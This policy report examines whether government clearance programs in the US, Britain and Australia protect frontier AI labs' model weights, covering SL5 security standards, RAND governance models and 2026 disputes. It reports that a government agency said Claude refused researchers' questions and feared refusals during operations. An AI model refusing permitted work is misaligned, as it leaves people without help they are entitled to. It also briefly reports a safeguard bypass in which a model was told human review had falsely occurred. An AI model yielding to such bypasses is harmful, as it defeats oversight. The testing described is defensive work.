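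The answer could change if a lab trained a model on classified data. Suppose an intelligence agency hires a cleared lab to adapt the lab's commercial model for analysts by training it on thousands of SECRET reports. The training changes the weights, and the adapted model may be able to summarise the reports or repeat passages from them.

Contractors have to apply existing classifications when they incorporate, paraphrase or restate classified information, or generate it "in new form". If a model is adapted using classified reports, its weights could well be a new form of those reports. The contracting agency would decide how much of a report must be recoverable from the weights for this to apply, since it has exclusive responsibility for classification guidance on its contracts.

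If the agency treated the adapted weights as SECRET, the lab would have to keep them in approved storage and run them on a system authorised for classified work. Only cleared employees who needed them for the contract could have access. The lab could seldom use foreign researchers, because non-citizens can get limited access only in rare cases, and never to intelligence information. The lab also couldn't sell the adapted model to the public.

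The original weights would stay unclassified, because they contain nothing from the reports. The lab would have two similar files, with the adapted copy in a secure room and the original wherever it keeps its commercial products. A thief would need the adapted copy to get the agency's secrets, but could get a powerful general-purpose model by taking the original.

If an agency paid a lab to build a new model for it, the lab would be producing the weights for the government. An official could then classify the weights if they met the other conditions, even if the lab had used only public data. An agency that subscribes to a model the lab already sells has not had the weights produced for it.

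Joint projects are harder to judge. The manual refers to information "partially or wholly" owned by the government or produced for it, so weights that a lab developed partly with public money might qualify. The parties would probably want to settle this in the contract. A lab that hoped to sell the model widely would have good reason to resist terms that might later let an official classify the model.

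Government testing could also produce classified information about a model without making the model itself classified. If officials tested how well a commercial model could break into military networks, they could classify the results because they produced them. The lab would need a clearance to read the report and approved storage to keep it. The model itself might stay on a commercial server, even if the report described its most dangerous abilities.

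### What reaches the rest of the firm

An American clearance doesn't make a lab's weights a protected secret, but it imposes some duties on the lab as a whole. The table shows how far the main duties extend under the manual.

| Duty | Whom or what it covers | Does it stop at cleared staff and sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing executives | The senior manager, security officer, insider threat official and any other key managers that DCSA selects | Yes, though the senior manager answers for all the cleared facility's operations |
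| Ownership checks | The firm, its parent companies and its foreign investors, lenders and sources of income | No |
| Insider threat program | Cleared personnel | Yes |
| Reporting suspicious contacts | Approaches to cleared employees and attempts to get into a cleared facility | Yes |
| Reporting damaging information about employees | Cleared employees | Yes |
| Reporting espionage and sabotage to the FBI | Any of the firm's locations | No |
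| Reporting cyber incidents to the Department of Defense | Systems approved for classified defence information, and others if a contract requires it | Mostly |
| Security training | Cleared employees | Yes |

Ownership checks are probably the part of the clearance process that most protects model weights. A foreign investor who can appoint a lab's directors might use that influence to gain access to its models as well as government secrets. Officials can require outside directors on the board, or have the investor's voting rights transferred to cleared US citizens. They can also require the lab to separate its email and networks from those of a foreign parent. A cleared lab must report when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer.

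These measures would make it harder for a foreign owner to obtain the weights, but the manual's primary consideration is protecting classified information. If the foreign influence comes from something other than ownership, such as a large customer, an acceptable remedy may be to separate the part of the firm that does classified work. The lab could separate a small government team and leave the customer's influence over the commercial business intact.

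For the insider threat program, the manual defines an insider as a cleared person with access to any government or company resource, including the company's networks. This includes a cleared engineer who also works on commercial models, but harm to the company's own information counts only to the extent that it affects the duty to protect classified information. An uncleared researcher who copies the weights onto a disk is not an insider under this definition. The lab could monitor everyone who handles weights, but the manual would not require it to.

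The duty to report espionage to the FBI comes closest to covering weights directly. It applies to actual, probable or possible espionage at any of the contractor's locations, even if the spies aren't after classified information. If a cleared lab suspected that a foreign agent had copied weights at an uncleared office, it would have to write promptly to the nearest FBI field office and send DCSA a copy. The report might help catch the agent, but it would come too late to prevent the copying.

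DCSA's reviews may extend to a contractor's employees and "all areas and receptacles" under the contractor's control, which could include a cage of servers holding model weights. But the inspectors' job is to verify that the contractor is protecting classified information and following the manual, which contains no standard for judging how well a company protects its own models.

The British checks on ownership and the board also concern the whole company. Australia may go furthest, because its governance requirements cover the company's policies, reporting and security culture even at Entry level. The Australian Department of Defence requires all security incidents to be reported, though it is unclear whether the theft of purely commercial weights would count as one.

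### What protecting weights would take

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a report on what labs would need to do to keep model weights from being stolen. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. It also sets out five security levels, of which Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest.

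In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a draft standard for reaching that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years on it, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge of techniques years ahead of anything public. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project inside a non-profit with participants from AI labs, chip suppliers and data centre operators (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there.

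Much of the draft would be familiar to a defence contractor. Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American specification for rooms that hold especially sensitive intelligence. DCSA can use the same directive when it approves a contractor's alarm system. The draft replaces "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", which includes the weights of any model that passes a capability threshold set by the lab. A lab could therefore have much the same walls and alarms as a government program, but use them to protect its own models.

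The draft divides a lab's computers into two zones. Systems that work directly with protected weights go into "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and approved code can run. The enclaves sit inside a larger research network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave makes it hard to steal a very large file even if every other defence fails. The limit also makes it hard to train a model across several sites, and the draft acknowledges that this might become infeasible. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks.

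Every office and data centre on the network must meet the standard. Rooms with access to protected information cannot have wireless devices or any windows that safety codes don't require. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft also protects valuable research and requires labs to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt their models. It calls for security features that chip makers would need to design into future processors.

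A clearance might help most with vetting. Under the draft, employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's background questionnaire, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this would be enough against the attackers they have in mind, and suggest labs may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts. Some of the people guarding a lab's weights could then be people the government had already cleared for other work. But a contractor may request only the clearances its classified work needs, so a contract that needed ten cleared engineers would not justify vetting another hundred to guard weights.

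Unlike the government programs, the draft also has no outside body to make a lab follow its rules for protecting weights. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its secure rooms, whereas under the American program DCSA must approve a contractor's storage and can revoke its clearance.

It is also only version 0.1 and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. The drafters say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards. If they are right, even classified weights would need the additional AI-specific measures to be protected against the strongest attackers.

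### A cleared office and a distant data centre

A lab might have its headquarters in Boston and keep its weights in a hall it rents in a commercial data centre in Iowa. The Navy hires it to study whether AI could help plan minesweeping, and the records of past exercises are classified SECRET. DCSA clears the Boston office and approves a locked suite for the records. The chief executive, the security officer, the insider threat official and twelve engineers get personnel clearances.

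DCSA considers clearing a company's other locations only if they need access to classified information. The Iowa site doesn't, so its doors and alarms do not have to meet the program's standards, and its technicians do not need clearances. The company that owns the data centre can also stay outside the program. If the lab moved the Navy suite to a branch in Washington, the Boston headquarters would still need a clearance at the same level, but the Iowa site still would not need one.

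Suppose a foreign intelligence officer befriends one of the twelve engineers, who can also log in to the weights from Boston. The lab must report the contact even if the officer never mentions minesweeping, because it suggests that an intelligence service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee. In this case, the clearance helps protect the weights.

If the officer instead bribes a technician in Iowa, the rule on suspicious contacts doesn't apply, because the technician has no clearance and works for another company. If the lab discovers the plot, it might have to tell the FBI, but that depends on whether a rented hall counts as one of the lab's own locations, which isn't clear.

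Hackers might avoid both buildings and copy the weights through an uncleared researcher's account. The manual's rule on cyber incidents would require a report only if the lab's contract covered its unclassified systems. Even then, the lab would only have to give Department of Defense investigators access to determine whether the hackers had taken any of the department's information, and which information.

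The Navy might later ask the lab to run its model on the SECRET records inside the Boston suite. The copy in the suite would then be on a system authorised for classified work, behind approved locks, but the original in Iowa would have no more protection than before. British and Australian rules would leave a similar gap.

Under the draft SL5 standard, the lab would first have to install shielded racks in the Iowa hall for the computers that process protected weights, and have a fully vetted employee escort the data centre's technicians on every visit. The research floor in Boston would need the same kind of secure construction if its staff were on the protected network. The Navy suite could stay as it was, provided it had no connection to that network.

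## How the entry rules apply to frontier AI labs

Several leading American AI labs have agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks, and at least five let government scientists test their models before release. Neither arrangement proves that a lab has a facility clearance, because an agency can use or test a company's product without showing the company anything classified.

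### Which labs do what for the government

On 1 May 2026, the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (which now includes the AI lab xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the department first named seven and added Oracle a few hours later. DW describes Reflection as a start-up making powerful open-source AI.

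In the 2 July letter, Warren's office complained that the department had released "no meaningful information" about contractual limits on its use of the models. Outsiders also can't tell from the announcement whether the labs' own employees have to see classified information, which determines whether the labs need clearances.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was missing from the list. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

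The courts reached different rulings under the two laws. On 27 August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them and called the department's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the Commerce Secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. A spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Anthropic has challenged the appeal ruling, but the ban was still in force on 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

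Under a separate arrangement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for national security risks. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating the earlier two.

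| Lab | Agreement for classified defence networks, announced 1 May 2026 | CAISI testing agreement, as of 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google (including Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection | Yes | Not named |
| Anthropic | No, and the department has since stopped using its products | Yes |
| Meta | Not named | Not named |

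Anthropic kept its testing agreement during the dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that the renegotiated agreement was in place while the government planned to phase out its use of Anthropic's tools over six months. Anthropic is therefore the closest real example of a lab with a testing agreement and no defence work, though it may have contracts with other agencies.

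Tom's Hardware also reported that every major American frontier lab now takes part in voluntary testing, but it counted only five and left out Meta. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met Meta and five other companies that had signed a White House AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month. Meta's absence from the two May lists doesn't prove that it has no government contracts.

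Some labs may have only unclassified contracts, such as a contract to sell a civilian agency the same chatbot they sell to banks. Under the NISP, these labs are in the same position as labs with no government customers.

Little is publicly known about what these agreements require of the labs' staff. The conclusions below about the five kinds of lab are inferences from the entry rules, except where a source is named.

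### An American lab with a classified contract

The Navy's contracting office can sponsor the Boston lab that the Navy hired to study minesweeping, because the lab's engineers can't do the study without reading SECRET records. If the lab gets its paperwork right and DCSA has no serious concerns about its foreign investors, it should receive a clearance. However, most of the resulting duties would not apply to the model weights in its Iowa data centre.

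An agreement to put a model on classified networks is a less certain basis for a clearance, because the government can run a copy of the model on its own computers with its own cleared staff. In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Wentz notes that Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. If OpenAI's engineers never saw the research, that project would give Los Alamos no reason to request a clearance for the company.

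The Anthropic litigation suggests that a lab may have little contact with its model after handing it over. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, its model for government users, after deployment. The court still thought it mattered that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The case for a clearance is much stronger if a lab's engineers have to repair the model on the classified network or retrain it on classified data. The military probably wants this kind of help from some of the eight companies, so at least a few of them are likely to have cleared staff, although the May announcement alone does not establish that they do.

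CSIS warns that as national laboratories become harder to penetrate, attackers have more reason to target partners with weaker security. The Iowa data centre could be one of those targets.

### When the classified work ends

When the minesweeping study ends, the Boston lab has to return the Navy's records or dispose of them as instructed. The same would apply to any copy of its model that the Navy classified because the lab trained it on those records. The lab would keep the original weights.

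The lab's clearance would not end automatically, so the lab could look for other classified work in the meantime. If it found none, DCSA could terminate the clearance for lack of need.

Termination would also remove some of the protection the clearance gave the rest of the company. DCSA would stop inspecting the lab, and its executives would have no basis for keeping their personnel clearances. If the government had made a foreign investor give up voting rights as a condition of the clearance, the investor could presumably ask for them back, and might then have more influence over a lab whose weights were worth more than when the contract began.

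The ban on Anthropic doing defence work does not automatically end any facility clearance the company has, but it could remove the need that justifies one. It is unclear whether Anthropic has a clearance. Steptoe notes that the law the appeals court relied on lets agencies exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as prime contracts. Anthropic therefore can't easily get around the ban by supplying Claude to a cleared defence contractor, which might otherwise have sponsored it for a clearance.

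Work for another part of the government could still justify a clearance. MeriTalk describes the California ruling as a victory over broader federal restrictions, so civilian agencies may be free to use Claude. If the Department of Energy, for example, needed Anthropic's engineers for classified research, that need could justify a clearance even though the Department of Defense no longer has one. Officials would still have to decide that giving the company access was consistent with national security, and they might well consider the appeals court's ruling.

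The government's evidence in that case, according to Steptoe, was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and held that the law did not require malicious intent. These grounds had little to do with how well Anthropic guards its secrets, so a lab can lose its defence work over a dispute about how the military uses its models. If the government relied on that work to keep the lab in an industrial security program, government oversight of the lab could lapse too, even though foreign spies would want the weights as much as before.

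### An American lab with only a testing agreement

NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, calls the arrangements with the labs "agreements" but does not specify their legal form. The website Doolpa (2026) identifies the three new ones as memoranda of understanding, which usually record what two parties intend to do without either buying anything.

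The legal form of an agreement probably matters less than what the lab has to do under it. Even a memorandum could count as a classified contract if the lab needed classified information to carry it out.

CAISI's testing can involve classified information, but the labs do not necessarily see it. NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", while Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports more definitely that the testing will take place in them. Officials could take a copy of a model into a secure room, test whether it can break into a military network and tell the lab nothing. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government may take part. The evaluators would need clearances for classified testing, but the developers might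 not.

A lab's engineers would need access if they had to work in the secure room, for example because the evaluators couldn't get an unreleased model to run properly. They would also need it if officials couldn't explain a flaw they had found without revealing something classified. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic uncovered ways to bypass the model's safety mechanisms, such as falsely claiming that human review had occurred. Anthropic then patched the flaws.

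Suppose the testers had instead found that a model could exploit a secret weakness in the Navy's communications. They would probably classify the finding, and the lab's engineers would need clearances to read it. Since the government would want the lab to fix the problem, it could argue that the engineers' access served a government requirement. A testing agreement could therefore establish the need required for sponsorship even though the government had bought nothing.

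The lab would still need a sponsor. A government sponsor must be a contracting activity, which has broad authority over acquisitions, and NIST's announcement does not indicate that CAISI has that authority. The request might have to come from another office in the Department of Commerce or from an agency whose evaluators had taken part in the test. If the sponsor was a contracting activity, it could ask for a limited clearance that covered only the testing agreement.

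To share an occasional classified finding with a lab, officials might prefer to grant access to two or three of its engineers as individuals and brief them in a government office. This would be much less work than investigating the lab's owners and executives. Clearing the lab itself would make more sense if it regularly received classified findings or had to keep them in its own offices.

If the lab did get a clearance, the main security duties would cover the engineers who read the findings, the executives whom DCSA required to hold clearances, and any room approved for storing the reports. As with the Boston lab, the ownership checks would cover the whole company, but the security duties would not cover the commercial weights.

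A clearance based on testing would also be easy to lose. The lab takes part voluntarily and could withdraw. CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Congress had not passed any of the draft legislation that would provide it. If CAISI closed or stopped sharing classified findings, the lab would need another basis for its clearance.

### Early government access under the 2026 executive order

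Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, may give labs another reason to see classified information. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

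Trump also ordered a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not authorise agencies to require a licence or approval before developers release a model.

The framework was finished by early August, but the White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

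A lab that learns its model is covered may want to know why. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and an assessment that revealed the benchmarks or the threshold would presumably be classified. The lab's staff would then need clearances to read it. The NSA is a more plausible sponsor than CAISI because it belongs to the Department of Defense and buys classified work from private companies. The order also set up a clearinghouse where the NSA, other agencies and AI companies coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities. A lab that joined might need access to classified details of an unpatched flaw.

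But the order does not mention facility clearances or entitle a lab to a full explanation. Officials could tell the lab only whether its model was above the threshold. They could also give one of its executives a classified briefing without clearing the company. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not use it to demand an assessment, let alone a sponsor.

The order also does more to protect a model in the government's hands than in the lab's. It subjects the government's access to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and to limits on use and disclosure. These conditions seem meant to reassure companies that officials won't leak or lose an unreleased model. The order sets no security standard for the lab's own offices or data centres, although one of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property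 from theft by adversaries.

### An American lab with neither

Suppose a Seattle start-up trains frontier models, sells them only to banks and has no testing agreement. It cannot apply for a clearance itself, and no agency or cleared contractor has a reason to sponsor it, so DCSA would never begin a review. The program would not cover any part of the company, even if its weights would be as useful to a foreign government as OpenAI's.

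The start-up could try to create the missing need by joining a cleared company's bid or persuading an agency to test its models. Reflection's place on the May list shows that a start-up can win an agreement for classified networks. But all these routes depend on another organization wanting to work with the start-up.

Executive Order 14409 lets any developer ask the government whether its model is covered, so the start-up can begin this step itself. In that respect, the framework is more like Australia's voluntary membership than the NISP is. But the answer would not give the start-up a clearance or lead to an inspection of its security, and the framework is hard to plan around because it is unpublished. Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

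If the start-up published its weights, as many open-source developers do, protecting them from theft would be pointless after release. Protection would still matter before release, when a thief could get the model months early or steal a version that the company had decided not to publish.

The start-up might also want a clearance for commercial reasons. SecureWorld quotes Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, as predicting that national security clearances will become as critical to a lab's valuation as its computing power. If he is right, more labs will look for sponsors, but wanting to impress investors would not count as a need.

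### A lab based in London

A London lab can get Facility Security Clearance only if a contracting authority requests it. The Ministry of Defence could do so if it wanted the lab to keep SECRET data at the lab's own office to train a model for military planners. If the lab's engineers could do all the work at a ministry site, they would need vetting, but the lab would not need clearance.

A voluntary testing agreement would therefore probably help a lab less in Britain than in the United States. If officials at the UK's AI Security Institute found a flaw in the lab's model and wrote a SECRET report about it, they could show the report to vetted engineers at a government office. But the Ministry of Defence's rules require a classified contract before the lab can hold its own copy, and a testing agreement might not count as one.

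A large defence company could also sponsor the lab. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written in the summer of 2026, mentions a coalition that plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model" with BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others. If one of those companies had clearance and wanted to share SECRET material with the London lab, it could apply on the lab's behalf. But the collaboration would have to support a Ministry of Defence programme, so building a British model from public data for ordinary customers would not be enough, even with defence companies involved.

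If the lab won classified work, the nationality and residence rules for directors could still be an obstacle, particularly if most of its board were American investors.

Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Google's May agreement with the US Department of Defense could not give the London office an American facility clearance, because the NISP admits only entities located in the United States. If the department wanted the London researchers to keep classified American material at their office, it could ask the British government to clear the site under a bilateral security arrangement. The same problem could arise if CAISI found a classified flaw while testing a Google DeepMind model and the engineers who could fix it were British. The two governments might then have to agree on what to show the engineers.

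### The Australian subsidiary of an American lab

The Australian Department of Defence states that "an overseas entity cannot be a DISP member". A San Francisco lab therefore can't join, but its Sydney subsidiary can apply without a sponsor.

The subsidiary might struggle to find a chief security officer, because a small sales office run by American managers may have no senior Australian citizen to take the post. It would also have to declare that a foreign company owns all its shares, probably supplies much of its revenue and may direct its daily operations, though none of this would automatically disqualify it.

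Without a Defence contract, the subsidiary would probably not get past Entry level. If it won a contract to host a model for the Australian military, the department's manager for that contract could support a request for a higher level.

Membership would cover the subsidiary but not its parent. If the Sydney staff used the parent's global corporate network to correspond with Defence, part of that network might have to meet the Australian cyber standard. The parent could avoid this by giving the subsidiary a small separate system hosted in Australia. The model weights could stay in an American data centre that Australian auditors would have no reason to visit.

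The US government might also limit what the Sydney office could do with the models. RUSI reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Under a similar order to the San Francisco lab, the Australian security officer could lose access to the models while remaining responsible for the subsidiary's compliance with DISP.

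The parent could work on Australian classified contracts without joining DISP. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the parent's home country must have a security of information agreement or arrangement with Australia, and the two governments must verify the company's practices by recognising its facility clearance. An American parent would therefore need an American clearance first. The Australian government's requirements could justify that clearance under American rules, but only if it wanted the parent to do classified work. The San Francisco lab would still need a sponsor even if it set up a subsidiary in Sydney.

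### The five cases compared

Entries in italics are inferences from the rules. The others restate what the rules or officials say.

| Lab | Who could start the process? | What need could someone show? | Where would it stop? | Which part of the company would be covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lab with a classified contract | The contracting agency or a cleared contractor | The lab's staff must see classified information to do the work | DCSA may end the clearance when nobody needs the lab to have access | *Mainly the staff and offices that handle classified information. Ownership checks cover the whole company, but a separate data centre with commercial weights stays outside.* |
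| American lab with only a testing agreement | *A contracting activity involved in the tests, perhaps in the Department of Commerce or the NSA* | *Staff must help with classified tests or read classified findings to fix a flaw* | *Probably before a request, if officials keep the findings to themselves or brief a few individuals* | *If it gets a clearance, the staff and rooms that handle the findings, plus ownership checks on the company* |
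| American lab with neither | *Nobody, until an agency or cleared contractor wants it for classified work* | *None* | *Before DCSA considers the company* | *None* |
| Lab based in London | A contracting authority, such as the Ministry of Defence or a cleared supplier | The lab must hold material above OFFICIAL on its own site for classified work | *Before a request, if it has no classified work or its staff can do the work at a government site* | The site that holds the material, with checks on the company's ownership and board. *A separate data centre with commercial weights stays outside.* |
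| Australian subsidiary of an American lab | The subsidiary itself, but not its overseas parent | An interest in joining the Defence supply chain for Entry level, and a Defence-related justification for higher levels | *At Entry level, unless it has a Defence job that justifies more* | *The subsidiary's security arrangements and the systems it uses to correspond with Defence, but not the parent's weights* |

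## Programs that could admit or oblige labs without government contracts

The Seattle start-up that sells its models only to banks cannot enter the American program, because no government body needs it for classified work. To protect the start-up's model weights, the government could still require a sponsor but accept national security as the reason for sponsorship. It could also open Homeland Security's CCIPP to AI developers, or let labs apply for membership as Australian firms do. Congress could also pass a law requiring the lab to join.

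The table shows how each design might work in the United States. Its entries combine existing rules with inferences about what officials would have to change.

| | Sponsorship on security grounds | CCIPP for AI developers | Membership modelled on DISP | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the entry rule that changes | What counts as a need | Which companies Homeland Security chooses | Who starts the process, and what counts as a need | Whether the lab has a choice |
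| Legal authority | Section 117.9 for access to classified information, and a new rule or agreement for weights | Executive Order 13691 and section 117.22 | Agreements with an agency, and a new rule if members are to get staff cleared | An act of Congress |
| Trigger | An agency decides that it needs the lab to have classified access for its own defence | Homeland Security selects the lab | The lab applies | The lab trains a model above a threshold |
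| Standard | NISP rules for classified information, and whatever the lab agrees to for weights | NISP rules for classified information only | A standard for weights in the membership terms | A standard for weights set by a regulator |
| Who pays | The government for clearances, the lab for its security | Homeland Security for most administration, the lab for its own defences | The lab, perhaps with grants | The lab for its security, the government for the regulator |
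| What happens on failure | The lab loses its clearance | The lab loses its access | Officials help it improve, then suspend or expel it | Fines, or an order to stop training or releasing models |
| Can the lab walk away? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by not developing the models the law covers |

An agency could come close to the first design under the present rules. Suppose the NSA learns from a secret source how a foreign intelligence service plans to break into AI data centres, and wants the Seattle start-up to prepare. The start-up's engineers would need classified access, and officials could argue that defending American models is a government requirement. But the resulting clearance would protect the NSA's secret, not the start-up's model weights. To cover the weights, the NSA would have to get the start-up to promise to secure them to a certain level in return for the briefings. The start-up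 could later give up the briefings and drop the promise.

Opening CCIPP to labs would be simpler, because Homeland Security already chooses the program's partners. But the agreement would still have to promote the security of critical infrastructure, and nobody would check how the labs responded to the warnings.

A membership program could set a security standard for model weights. The ban on self-application covers only facility clearances, so an agency could let labs apply for a separate status. The agency would need a rule change to let members have staff cleared without classified work. Australia already accepts applications, so its Department of Defence would mainly have to recognize protecting weights as a business need and extend its cyber standard to the systems that hold them.

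### What RAND found in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), examines how American industries get companies to adopt security standards. It counts seven case studies but lists eight. Three apply to companies that work for the government: the NISP, cybersecurity rules for defence contractors, and FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies. The other five cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, health records and payment cards. The researchers also reviewed published work and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

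Few of the interviewees were working at AI labs, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. More importantly, public data on companies' security was too limited to show which schemes protect best. The study is therefore better evidence of why companies comply than of how many thefts a scheme prevents.

The schemes have different purposes. Electricity companies and card processors wanted to stop one careless company from endangering the rest. The chemical and nuclear rules protect neighbours, who would suffer from a disaster but have no say in a plant's security budget. The NISP protects the government's own information, and Mitch and colleagues note that firms may opt out if they find it too burdensome and don't rely on government contracts. A lab whose model could help attackers cause a disaster if stolen is more like a chemical plant, but the NISP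 covers it only as a contractor.

A voluntary scheme can become mandatory, as happened with the electric grid. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to promote reliability. Some companies did not fully follow its standards, and the body itself asked for legal power to enforce them. Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

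Programs also need to check companies' security. The Department of Defense used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some had not set up multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors.

### RAND's four models for AI labs

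Mitch and colleagues used these cases to design three schemes for AI developers, and added a fourth option without binding standards.

| Model | Who would run it | Which labs it would cover | What happens to a lab that fails | Does it depend on a wish to sell to government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce, created by Congress | All developers, with the strictest rules for those that use the most computing power | Fines, suspended operations and public disclosure | No |
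| Authorization for federal use | The General Services Administration, through an extension of FedRAMP | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Suspension or loss of authorization | Yes |
| Industry certification | A consortium of labs and security experts | Labs that join | Loss of certification and public disclosure | No |
| Self-regulation with government help | The labs, with help from agencies | Labs that accept the help | Nothing beyond commercial consequences | No |

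Authorization for federal use would be the quickest binding scheme to set up, because the White House budget office could start it with a policy memo and a new purchasing rule. It could also protect much more than the NISP does. A lab can now supply a model to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying that service's controls where it develops the model. Under this scheme, a lab whose model analysed Secret or Top Secret data would have to meet the equivalent of SL5. That should protect the Boston lab's weights in Iowa as well as the Navy's records.

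Until labs could reach that level, though, agencies would have to relax the requirement or stop using frontier models for classified work. The Seattle start-up could still ignore the scheme and keep selling to banks.

Government-enforced standards would cover a lab whether or not it had government contracts. Developers would register their models and report how many calculations they used in training. A lab that used more than 10²⁶ would have to plan its defences against foreign states and let government hackers test them. It would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. If a lab fell short of the standards, the regulator would first give it a deadline to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical one. For the worst violations, fines might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to 2% of the lab's annual revenue. The regulator could also stop the lab from training or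 releasing models.

In an industry consortium, labs would write the standards themselves. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept outside audits and the consortium's rulings. The consortium would publish a list of certified models. Mitch and colleagues think this scheme gives labs the weakest reasons to take part, and that the consortium might keep its standards low to attract members.

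The fourth model offers labs intelligence, tests by government hackers and help with vetting staff. It also includes work on technical standards, which even a willing lab may lack. The researchers compared 126 measures for protecting weights with existing standards and found no formal standard for several of them, such as monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights.

They rate self-regulation lowest for security and compliance and the government-enforced scheme highest, though that scheme would also burden companies most. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The researchers do not recommend one model for every purpose, because the choice depends largely on how much harm policymakers think frontier AI could do.

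### A national program to reach SL5

Bringing a lab into a security program does not give it defences that nobody has built yet. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would have the government develop the tools for SL5 now, so that labs or agencies could adopt them quickly if AI became critical to national security. The White House's National Security Council and science office would lead the joint effort by the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy, the NSA and other agencies. The government could later require the tools, reward labs for using them or leave the decision to the labs.

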